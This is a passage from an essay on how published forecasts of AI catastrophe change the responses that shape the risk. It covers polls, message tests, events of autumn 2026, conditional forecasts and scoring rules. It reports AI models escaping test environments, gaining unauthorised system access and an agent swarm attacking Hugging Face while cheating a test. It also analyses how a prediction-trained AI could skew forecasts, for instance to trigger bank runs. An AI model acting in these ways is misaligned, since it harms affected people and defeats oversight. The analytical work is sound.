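Probability theory gives a reason not to expect much more. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 5% chance that METR will find these abilities. To keep the average at 0.12%, the sceptic's estimate after such a finding can be at most 0.12/0.05 = 2.4%, which is still a twentyfold increase. An event that sceptics thought unlikely could therefore move them much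 further than two months of argument did, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people partly wait for one another, their beliefs may barely move for years and then move together.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, and most had probably thought about AI risk for a long time. Ministers and voters with weaker opinions may be easier to move. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that publishing a well-argued forecast of 20% will persuade readers of that number.

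### What the public makes of extinction

The public seems to have only partly absorbed the experts' forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance to the smaller kind of AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050), compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make Americans act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic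 groups. Their best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame three habits of mind: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. An apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that moved the American public in 1983. They argue that it did so because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover.

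The test can't show that extinction warnings have no effect. It ranked messages against one another without a control group, so even the lowest-ranked theme might have made people more likely to act. It also recorded what people found compelling, but nobody checked whether they later signed anything. The team works in advocacy and communications and favours campaigns about everyday harms. Still, its data on internet searches also suggest that extinction warnings have had little effect. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the best-known warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Yet in several polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so many people apparently have this concern without doing much about it.

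The careful wording that makes a forecast accurate may also weaken people's reaction to it. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) discusses a post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave, with careful qualifications, perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg writes that anyone who really expected this would be frantic, so a calm tone makes readers doubt that the forecaster means it. This is one blogger's impression, but it fits the way people judge other warnings.

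Louder warnings can also backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their sensationalism made a backlash inevitable. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has an interest in which warnings people consider sensible.

### Autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, warnings, incidents and political decisions came so close together that they are hard to separate. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a large group of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

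Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the announcement more than Sanders's views.

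Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

*We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) points out that none of this was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014, and two other researchers had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only a year before. Ball wonders why a junior researcher's posts had such an impact, and suggests that they were the final straw after growing unease about the speed of AI. If so, the forecast mattered mainly because of its timing. Who made it probably mattered too, because Coxon had given up his job, which is stronger evidence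 of sincerity, which Wennerberg doubted, than any probability could be.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind, both of them events rather than other people's forecasts. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do.

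Forecasts still played a part in how Amodei interpreted those events. He wrote that the attack was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but he took it seriously because he considered what an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might do. He feared that such a swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had also worked on AI risk for about a decade, so he was closer to the reader who starts at 10% than to the one who starts at 1%.

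The other companies reacted quickly. ABC News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to one of Amodei's proposals, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

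This is the clearest case so far of a public warning followed by action. But Amodei also made a specific request, as the head of a leading competitor that was already committing to the same step. A forecast of the same danger from an outsider would probably have achieved less. Altman also had his own reason to act, since OpenAI's system had carried out the attack.

The action was also modest. Evaluators can report problems, but their presence doesn't slow development. In November, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development but still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI delayed its initial public offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence. On the same day, it announced products designed to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

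The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a voluntary, one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and presents it as a response to that year's safety failures. President Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI. A few days later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he turned down further cooperation with China, although his government had just agreed to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

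### The midterm elections

In an NBC exit poll for the November 3 election, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

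These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can call AI a major factor and still vote for the party they always support. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity prices and noise. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. This fits the message test, in which messages about everyday concerns did better than messages about extinction.

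These votes could still reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if few of the voters had catastrophe in mind. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity, and slower expansion could give safety research more time. A forecaster should include any resulting reduction in risk in q, because treating it as a reaction to published forecasts would make R look steeper than it is.

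Campaign money is a more plausible sign of influence. Groups that Gage classes as concerned with AI safety or as AI populists spent $44.4 million, while groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million. At least some donors to the safety and populist groups were presumably worried about catastrophe. All 11 candidates the populist groups opposed lost, although many might have lost anyway in such a lopsided election.

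Hashim thinks Congress has become much more likely to pass strong AI legislation. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto it, and that analysts expect AI spending to stay robust in 2027.

### Will governments restrict a release?

Before any of this, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Read as a single forecast, these figures imply roughly a one-in-six chance of a restriction in any year after 2028, if there has been none before then.

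The experts who expected early action took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI already had dangerous abilities. Those who expected a delay thought such restraint by companies would make government action less necessary. The White House accord gives this second argument some support.

On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count for the question because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can intervene abruptly, as the government in the example does above 20%.

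### Should governments act on these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction, because nobody can justify the numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- A forecaster can derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, whose impacts follow physical laws, but no such theory covers AI progress and politics.
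- A forecaster can offer a personal judgement and ask for trust. On AI extinction, such judgements differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

A good record on other questions is weak evidence that someone forecasts tiny risks accurately, because ordinary scores barely penalise exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better average Brier score.

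That figure overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. But only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. These would still be ordinary events, such as rare floods, and skill at estimating their probability may not carry over to AI takeover.

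They also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess isn't one. They therefore favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is too low to justify restrictions. Suppose a rule would halve the risk, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as costly as the rule. The rule is worth adopting if the risk exceeds 0.2%, so a government that rejects it because of its cost is assuming that the risk is lower. The rule is worth adopting at either of the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, although they differ by a factor of eight. If a catastrophe were only 100 times as costly as the rule, the threshold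 would be 2% and the two groups would disagree about whether to adopt it.

The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer the political argument.

A government may owe people a better reason for restricting them than for leaving them alone, even when the expected harm is equal. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so it needs as much support as the forecasts they reject.

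In practice the two sides could agree on a good deal. Outside evaluators and incident reports are cheap and would be useful at almost any level of risk. How likely catastrophe is matters most for expensive measures such as halting development. The evidence has changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that little could shift anyone's beliefs about the risk. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about how AI agents behave, though it doesn't show how often such behaviour would end in extinction.

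Another reader pointed out that an overall probability of AI catastrophe can mislead a government, and that better evidence wouldn't solve this problem. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected an effort to deflect it to succeed, the overall chance of disaster might be close to zero, but cancelling the effort because the chance was so low would be absurd.

### The likely size of the response

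The laboratories reacted in 2026 by becoming slightly more cautious, but incidents prompted much of the change. The longer record is harder to judge. Amodei says his belief that people's choices could reduce the risks of AI led to the founding of Anthropic, and he concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. Founding Anthropic may be the largest single action that worry about AI has produced. People still disagree about whether it made the world safer, and warnings may also contribute to a race to develop AI.

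Governments have probably reduced the risk a little, mostly through voluntary measures. Their response could suddenly become much larger, most likely after an incident, and earlier forecasts would then influence how officials understood the incident. Among the public, forecasts of extinction seem to have strongly influenced a small number of people, including some researchers and probably some donors, but they have had very little effect on most voters.

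This suggests that one more forecast from an ordinary expert panel would lower the risk only slightly. In the formula R(p) = q − sp, a value of s below 0.1 seems a reasonable guess, although nobody has measured it. If q is 10% and s is 0.1, the self-consistent forecast is 10/1.1, or about 9.1%. That correction is tiny compared with the eightfold disagreement between experts and superforecasters, so for now such a panel would do better to improve its estimate of q. The head of a leading laboratory who publishes a forecast just after a serious incident can't assume that s is this small.

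## Stating the forecast as a set of conditionals

A forecaster who can't predict how people will react to a forecast can publish a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability of catastrophe for each possible reaction. A single overall probability combines a judgement about how people will respond with a judgement about how dangerous AI will be after each response. Publishing a forecast mostly affects how people respond, so a conditional forecast leaves out the first judgement.

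Take the earlier case of a government that acts only when the published risk is above 20%. No single number was right there, but these two are:

- 50% if the government does not act
- 5% if it does

Suppose a forecast correctly puts the risk at 5% if ministers act and 50% if they ignore it. The forecaster no longer has to choose between a warning that prompts action and one that is accurate, because the 50% can alarm ministers and remain true after they have acted. Ministers do have to read the forecast differently, by comparing the two figures or checking whether the 5% is above their limit.

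### When a correct conditional forecast must exist

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this remedy is guaranteed to succeed. They write F for the published forecast, A for people's response and Y for the outcome. The notation do(F) means that someone has published F. A conditional forecast is correct if, for every response a,

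F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F)).

The left side is the stated probability of the outcome after response a, and the right side is the true one. F appears on both sides, which is the same circularity as in R(p) = p. The circle breaks if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Once you know how people responded, you learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing the forecast. The right side of the first equation then no longer depends on F, so the forecaster can publish it without correction, and it is the only correct forecast. This holds even if the government reacts abruptly, because R does not have to be continuous.

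A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if the response carries all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, and the response and the outcome share no hidden cause. Boeken and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for this guarantee when we know only which things influence which. If either fails, some world that fits that description has no correct conditional forecast.

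The proof uses an example in which the forecast affects the risk independently of the response. Whatever the response, the true risk is 5% if the figure 50% appears anywhere in the forecast, and 50% if it doesn't. A forecaster who writes 50% for any response is wrong about that response, because the risk is then 5%, while one who never writes 50% is wrong about every response, because the risk is then 50%.

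This world is contrived, and Boeken and colleagues point out that a correct forecast can exist without the two conditions. For example, the 1954 fixed-point argument still applies if the remaining influence is smooth.

In their own example, which also has a threshold, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing prevents the cases. The correct conditional forecast is many cases without distancing and few with it.

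### Reactions that the conditions leave out

With AI, the first condition fails easily. A warning can reach investors, rival laboratories and the training data of AI systems, whatever the government does. Suppose the forecaster publishes a 50% risk of catastrophe without new laws and a 5% risk with them. No laws pass, but the laboratories are frightened by the 50% figure and test more, and the risk falls to 45%. The forecast for "no new laws" is now five percentage points too high.

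The forecaster can add the laboratories' response to the conditions, but the list soon becomes unmanageable. Three governments and four companies, each choosing among three levels of caution, produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The forecaster has to pick a few important responses and accept some error from leaving out the rest.

That error may still be much smaller than the original problem. If the laboratories remove one point of risk for every ten points of no-law risk the forecaster publishes, the self-consistent figure solves p = 50 − 0.1p, which gives about 45.5%. The forecaster then needs a correction of less than five points, whereas the original forecast faced a 45-point jump that no single number could match.

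Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention another approach, used by researchers who forecast Covid in Germany and Poland, which is to look only a short way ahead so that new policies have little time to change the numbers. A similarly short-range forecast of AI catastrophe might be accurate, but it would leave people little time to prevent the catastrophe.

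### Sleepwalk bias

Many people who forecast disasters don't say what response they are assuming. Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug.

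Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. People also mix up predictions (what they would bet on) and warnings (what they think will happen unless someone acts). A warning that readers take as a prediction will look too pessimistic.

The examples don't show how common the bias is, because people also saw some disasters coming and failed to stop them, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. A fair test would need a representative sample of old warnings, which would be hard to assemble. Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried, not that people never sleepwalk into disaster. He also cautioned against relaxing because of it, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

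The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* applies the idea to AI, suggesting that at least some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people silently assuming different responses to it. Suppose two experts agree about the technology, and both put the risk at 50% without government action and 5% with it. One thinks government has a 10% chance of acting, and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. Their overall estimates are then 45.5% and 9.5%, so one seems much more pessimistic about AI than the other, even though they disagree only about whether government will act.

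Readers often can't tell from published figures what kind of disagreement lies behind them. The Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported Evan Hubinger's estimate, but its headline states no condition. Christiano's estimate of even odds was for a world that develops AI as fast as possible. Hubinger's lower bound might reflect more confidence in AI, more confidence in governments, or a different definition of disaster.

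Unstated conditions could explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of effort, from 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. One person's estimate can therefore vary elevenfold depending on the response. That range is wide enough to cover many disputes among people who work on AI safety, but not the gap between the two groups that argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 and ended at 0.12% and 20%, about 170 times apart. Greenblatt's figure for the best response is still far above the sceptics' overall estimate. The two groups would still disagree after stating their conditions, though they would better understand what they disagreed about.

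### Climate scenarios

Climate science has the best-known conditional forecasts. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of warming by the end of the century for each of five emission scenarios, rather than one overall forecast. The estimates ranged from 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels in the lowest scenario to 4.4°C in the highest. If a government cuts emissions because of the 4.4°C estimate, that doesn't make the estimate wrong, because it applies only to the highest-emission scenario.

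Boeken and colleagues use this as an example of a conditional forecast, and it comes close to meeting their first condition. A climate report affects the planet's temperature almost entirely by changing what people emit, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect regardless of who emits it or why.

AI has no such convenient measure of the response. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk depends hugely on what people do during a slowdown in AI development, so the slowdown's length is an imperfect guide. Five years of serious safety research could be worth more than ten years of waiting. A forecast conditional on "a five-year slowdown" therefore still contains a guess about how people would use those years.

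Forecasters can also condition on how the technology develops. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter (a collapse in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. Policymakers can test a proposed policy against each. The LEAP panel similarly gives separate figures for slow and rapid progress. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't remove the feedback, because a published figure for rapid progress can still change what governments do if progress is rapid.

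### The conditions attached to AI forecasts

AI researchers have begun to state the conditions on their forecasts, though often loosely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts a "high likelihood of catastrophe" on the "default trajectory". Readers can tell from this that the estimate is a warning, but "default" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody does anything new, or that people do roughly what one would expect, which may include passing some laws.

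The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a more specific forecast on November 10, 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the increase. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

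The prediction includes a condition in brackets, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post says it is incredibly urgent to pause or slow the most advanced AI development. Because of the condition, persuading people to pause would leave the forecast untested rather than count against it.

The group could have made the condition more precise by stating in advance how long a delay must be to count as a substantial slowdown. Suppose the leading companies spend three extra months on safety tests and the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2028. Without that threshold, a critic could call the forecast wrong, and a defender could reply that three months was a substantial slowdown.

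### A prediction and a recommendation

The AI Futures Project put its prediction in one scenario, *AI 2027*, and its recommendation in another, *AI 2040*. In the second, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything), and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

The separation isn't complete, and the team explains why. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the adoption of the plan as a recommendation, but presents the effects that follow as predictions. In the notation above, the scenario is a long description of Y given one value of A. It also outlines four alternatives:

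| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also acts to hold China back |
| A | Agrees with China on a slower, transparent and verified path |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security policy, Kokotajlo said that the list leaves out other options, such as slowing down alone and hoping that China follows. He also regretted that little of importance happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and he now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first. A complete conditional forecast would also need a figure for domestic regulation.

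A single condition can also cover very different futures. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. One danger is that the deal collapses after countries have built many more data centers. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a renewed race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The plan therefore includes a way to disable the new data centers if the deal fails.

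A forecast conditional on signing the deal can hide how much the risk depends on whether the deal lasts. Suppose the deal has an 80% chance of lasting, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance of collapsing, with a 55% risk. The average risk is 15%, but a government that signs the deal and doubts it will last would estimate a much higher risk.

*Plan A by AI 2040* discusses an objection that goes further, which is that if progress would have been gradual anyway and the risk of extinction only 10%, a deal that collapsed could create a fast race. The post questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk, and suggests that knowing how to align AI matters too. Both sides are arguing about the risk after one particular response, which is the argument a conditional forecast is meant to encourage.

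### The response that nobody tries

Only one response follows a forecast, so if the government acts, nobody observes what the risk would have been without action. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A forecast is *observationally correct* if it is right about the risk under every response that could still happen once the forecast is out, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the risk under the responses that can't.

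In the threshold example, a government that reads "50% without action, 5% with it" is certain to act, but it would also act on "90% without action, 5% with it" or "21% without action, 5% with it". All three forecasts lead to the same response and the same 5% risk, so they are all observationally correct, and no later event can show which no-action figure was right. A forecaster who wants the government to act can therefore exaggerate that figure without fear of exposure. Stating the forecast as conditionals moves the conflict between honesty and prevention to the no-action figure but doesn't remove it.

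Climate scientists can at least test their models on past emissions and temperatures, but there has been no AI catastrophe to test forecasts against. Evaluators can test parts of the case for the no-action figure, such as whether today's systems evade control, but forecasters must still use judgement to turn those results into a probability of catastrophe.

### Readers who drop the condition

A conditional forecast helps only if readers remember the condition. The full title of the November post by Lifland and colleagues includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" but doesn't mention a slowdown. Climate forecasts have had the same problem. Researchers and journalists often presented RCP8.5, the highest scenario in an earlier set, as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it was an unlikely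 worst case.

Separating prediction from recommendation didn't prevent confusion either. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists as a common objection to *AI 2040* that it "conflates realistic prediction with aspiration". The scenario mixes the two by design. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. Readers have to track which events the team expects and which it only hopes for.

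Dropping the condition can do harm. If ministers remember only the "5%" from the threshold example, they will think the risk is below their limit and do nothing, and the risk will be 50%. The forecast will have been correct for both responses, but it will not have helped ministers reduce the risk.

Schubert noticed that a warning of disaster "if no action is taken" may not alarm anyone, because everyone knows that someone will act. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists as sounding more alarming in the media than in their papers, perhaps because they fear that a forecast which allows for society's response will weaken the concern that drives that response. A conditional forecast lets them publish figures with and without the response, but it can't make readers give both equal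 attention. Adding a figure that assumes governments do what they have already promised would help, since few readers could dismiss that condition as unrealistic.

### Who still needs the overall number

People who can't affect the outcome still want one figure. An insurer, a pension fund or a small country deciding how much to spend on preparations needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, all things considered. That figure is

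overall risk = sum over all responses of (chance of the response × risk after it).

Publishing the forecast can leave the second factor unchanged, but it changes the first, which is a prediction of how readers will behave. The forecaster therefore still has to find a number that stays correct after readers react to it.

Estimates of which plan will be followed are also very unstable. Lawfare reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D, the all-out race, from 30% to 20%. He made these changes less than a month after the scenario came out. Suppose a race carries a 60% risk and each of the other plans carries a 30% risk. Moving ten points of probability from the race to the other plans then lowers the overall risk by three points, even if the estimated risk of each plan stays the same.

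The government has less use for the overall figure, because it depends partly on the forecaster's prediction of what ministers will do. To decide whether to act, a minister needs to know how much the risk would fall if the government acted, which the overall figure doesn't show.

### When action seems to raise the risk

Even a government that reads every condition in the forecast carefully can be misled if the theorem's second condition fails and a hidden cause affects both the government's response and the outcome. Suppose officials see confidential signs of how dangerous AI is. There is a 30% chance that the signs are bad, and officials are much more likely to act if they are.

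| | Bad signs (30% of worlds) | Good signs (70% of worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government acts | 90% | 10% |
| Risk without action | 60% | 4% |
| Risk with action | 30% | 2% |

Action halves the risk in both kinds of world. Now imagine 1,000 such worlds, and sort them only by whether the government acts.

- It acts in 270 worlds with bad signs and 70 with good signs. Catastrophe follows in about 82 of these 340 worlds, or 24%.
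- It doesn't act in 30 worlds with bad signs and 630 with good signs. Catastrophe follows in about 43 of these 660 worlds, or 7%.

A forecaster could truthfully publish "24% if the government acts, 7% if it doesn't" because governments mostly act when the risk is already high. But a reader would conclude that action more than triples the risk. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, but this doesn't show that hospitals are killing them. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

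Publishing these figures could make them false. Suppose the figures led officials to act less often, in only 60% of worlds with bad signs and 5% of the others. The overall risk would rise from 12.6% to 15.3%. The risk after inaction would rise from 7% to 13%, because the worlds where nobody acted would now include more of the dangerous ones. The published 7% would therefore be too low even for a government that did not act, which is the case it was meant to describe.

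One solution is to include the signs in the conditions and publish all four risks in the table. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that use background information in this way. This solution works only if the forecaster knows what the officials are reacting to, which is hard to find out when the evidence is confidential.

Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate the risk if the government acted regardless of the signs, and the risk if it never acted. These are about 10% and 21%, which correctly shows that action halves the danger. Which pair of numbers experts give depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "How likely is catastrophe in worlds where governments restrict AI?" is 24%, while the answer to "How likely would catastrophe be if governments were made to restrict AI, whatever they had seen?" is 10%.

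The same ambiguity affects the 15% risk under Plan A. The Hugging Face attack made Kokotajlo think a deal was more likely, but it was also evidence that AI systems are hard to control. If the United States and China agree only after several worse incidents, deals will tend to happen in the worlds where AI is most dangerous, so a high rate of catastrophe in those worlds would not be a reason to refuse the deal.

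## Rewarding forecasters for honest numbers

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, a forecaster who knows the self-consistent number may still earn a better Brier score by publishing a slightly inaccurate one.

### How a less accurate forecast gets a better score

Take the earlier response function, R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, for which 29.6% is self-consistent. A forecaster who publishes p should expect a Brier score (lower is better) of

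(p − R)² + R(1 − R).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and is zero when p = R. The second penalizes unpredictability and applies even to a perfectly accurate forecaster. It is largest when R is 50% and falls to zero as R approaches 0% or 100%. Normally a forecaster can't change the second term, but here the forecast changes both. Substituting for R gives 1.7p² − 1.15p + 0.4, which is lowest at p = 1.15/3.4, or 33.8%.

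| Published forecast | True risk | Inaccuracy penalty | Unpredictability penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6% | 29.6% | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.2085 |
| 33.8% | 28.2% | 0.0032 | 0.2023 | 0.2055 |
| 40% | 26% | 0.0196 | 0.1924 | 0.2120 |

Overstating the risk frightens people into reducing it, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A small overstatement adds very little to the penalty for inaccuracy because the error is squared. Raising the forecast one percentage point above 29.6% adds about 0.0002 to that penalty and takes about 0.0014 off the penalty for unpredictability.

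Setting the derivative to zero gives a general rule for the best-scoring forecast:

p − R(p) = slope of R × (p − 0.5).

Under this rule, the error can go either way. If the risk would be 90% without a forecast and people react as before, the self-consistent forecast is 66.7%, but the forecaster scores best by publishing 63.2%. The lower figure alarms people less, which raises the true risk from 66.7% to 67.9%.

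The error can also be large compared with a small risk. With a no-forecast risk of 10% and the weak reaction that seemed plausible for an ordinary expert panel (s = 0.1), the self-consistent forecast is 9.1%. The best-scoring forecast is 12.5%, even though publishing it would make the true risk about 8.8%. Allowing for people's reaction lowers the forecast by less than one point from 10%, but aiming for the best score then raises it by more than three.

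A human forecaster probably wouldn't discover this by trial and error. The gain of 0.003 in the first example is so small that it would take about 24,000 forecasts of each kind to distinguish it reliably from luck. An AI system trained on millions of forecasts could learn this, provided the training outcomes reflected the effects of its forecasts.

### Can a different scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found a response function with a slope below 1 whose only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. They also proved that if smooth response functions are drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

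With only two outcomes, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, the error can be made arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how steep R can be. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a scoring rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. For R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, such a rule can reduce the error to one percentage point, so that the forecaster publishes 28.9% when the truth is 29.9%. But the penalty for the same small misreport is then about 340 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and over a trillion times as large near 90% as near 10%. They proved that every scoring rule that keeps the error small has extremely uneven stakes. They point out that nobody would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half.

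With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For weak reactions, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the steepness of R. This limit applies to a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, which has four possible outcomes: a catastrophe in one of the three periods, or none by 2100.

The team also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, using 948 random linear response functions. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the stated and true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The simulation shows that substantial errors aren't confined to contrived cases, although random response functions can't show how large the error would be for AI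 forecasts.

Their example shows how this incentive could lead an AI trained only to predict well to learn to start bank runs. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, and depositors react. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. But under their response function, the AI would get its best expected Brier score by publishing 100%, which would make the chance of a run 94.6%. Its expected score would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the harmless and accurate forecast of 10% (lower scores are better).

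Requiring self-consistency wouldn't fully solve this, because the AI could still choose among the three numbers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards that choice as the real danger, since a capable system could use it to favour outcomes it likes. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. Roughly, it is the smallest set containing exactly the risks that could follow if readers acted on any part of the answer or got no answer.

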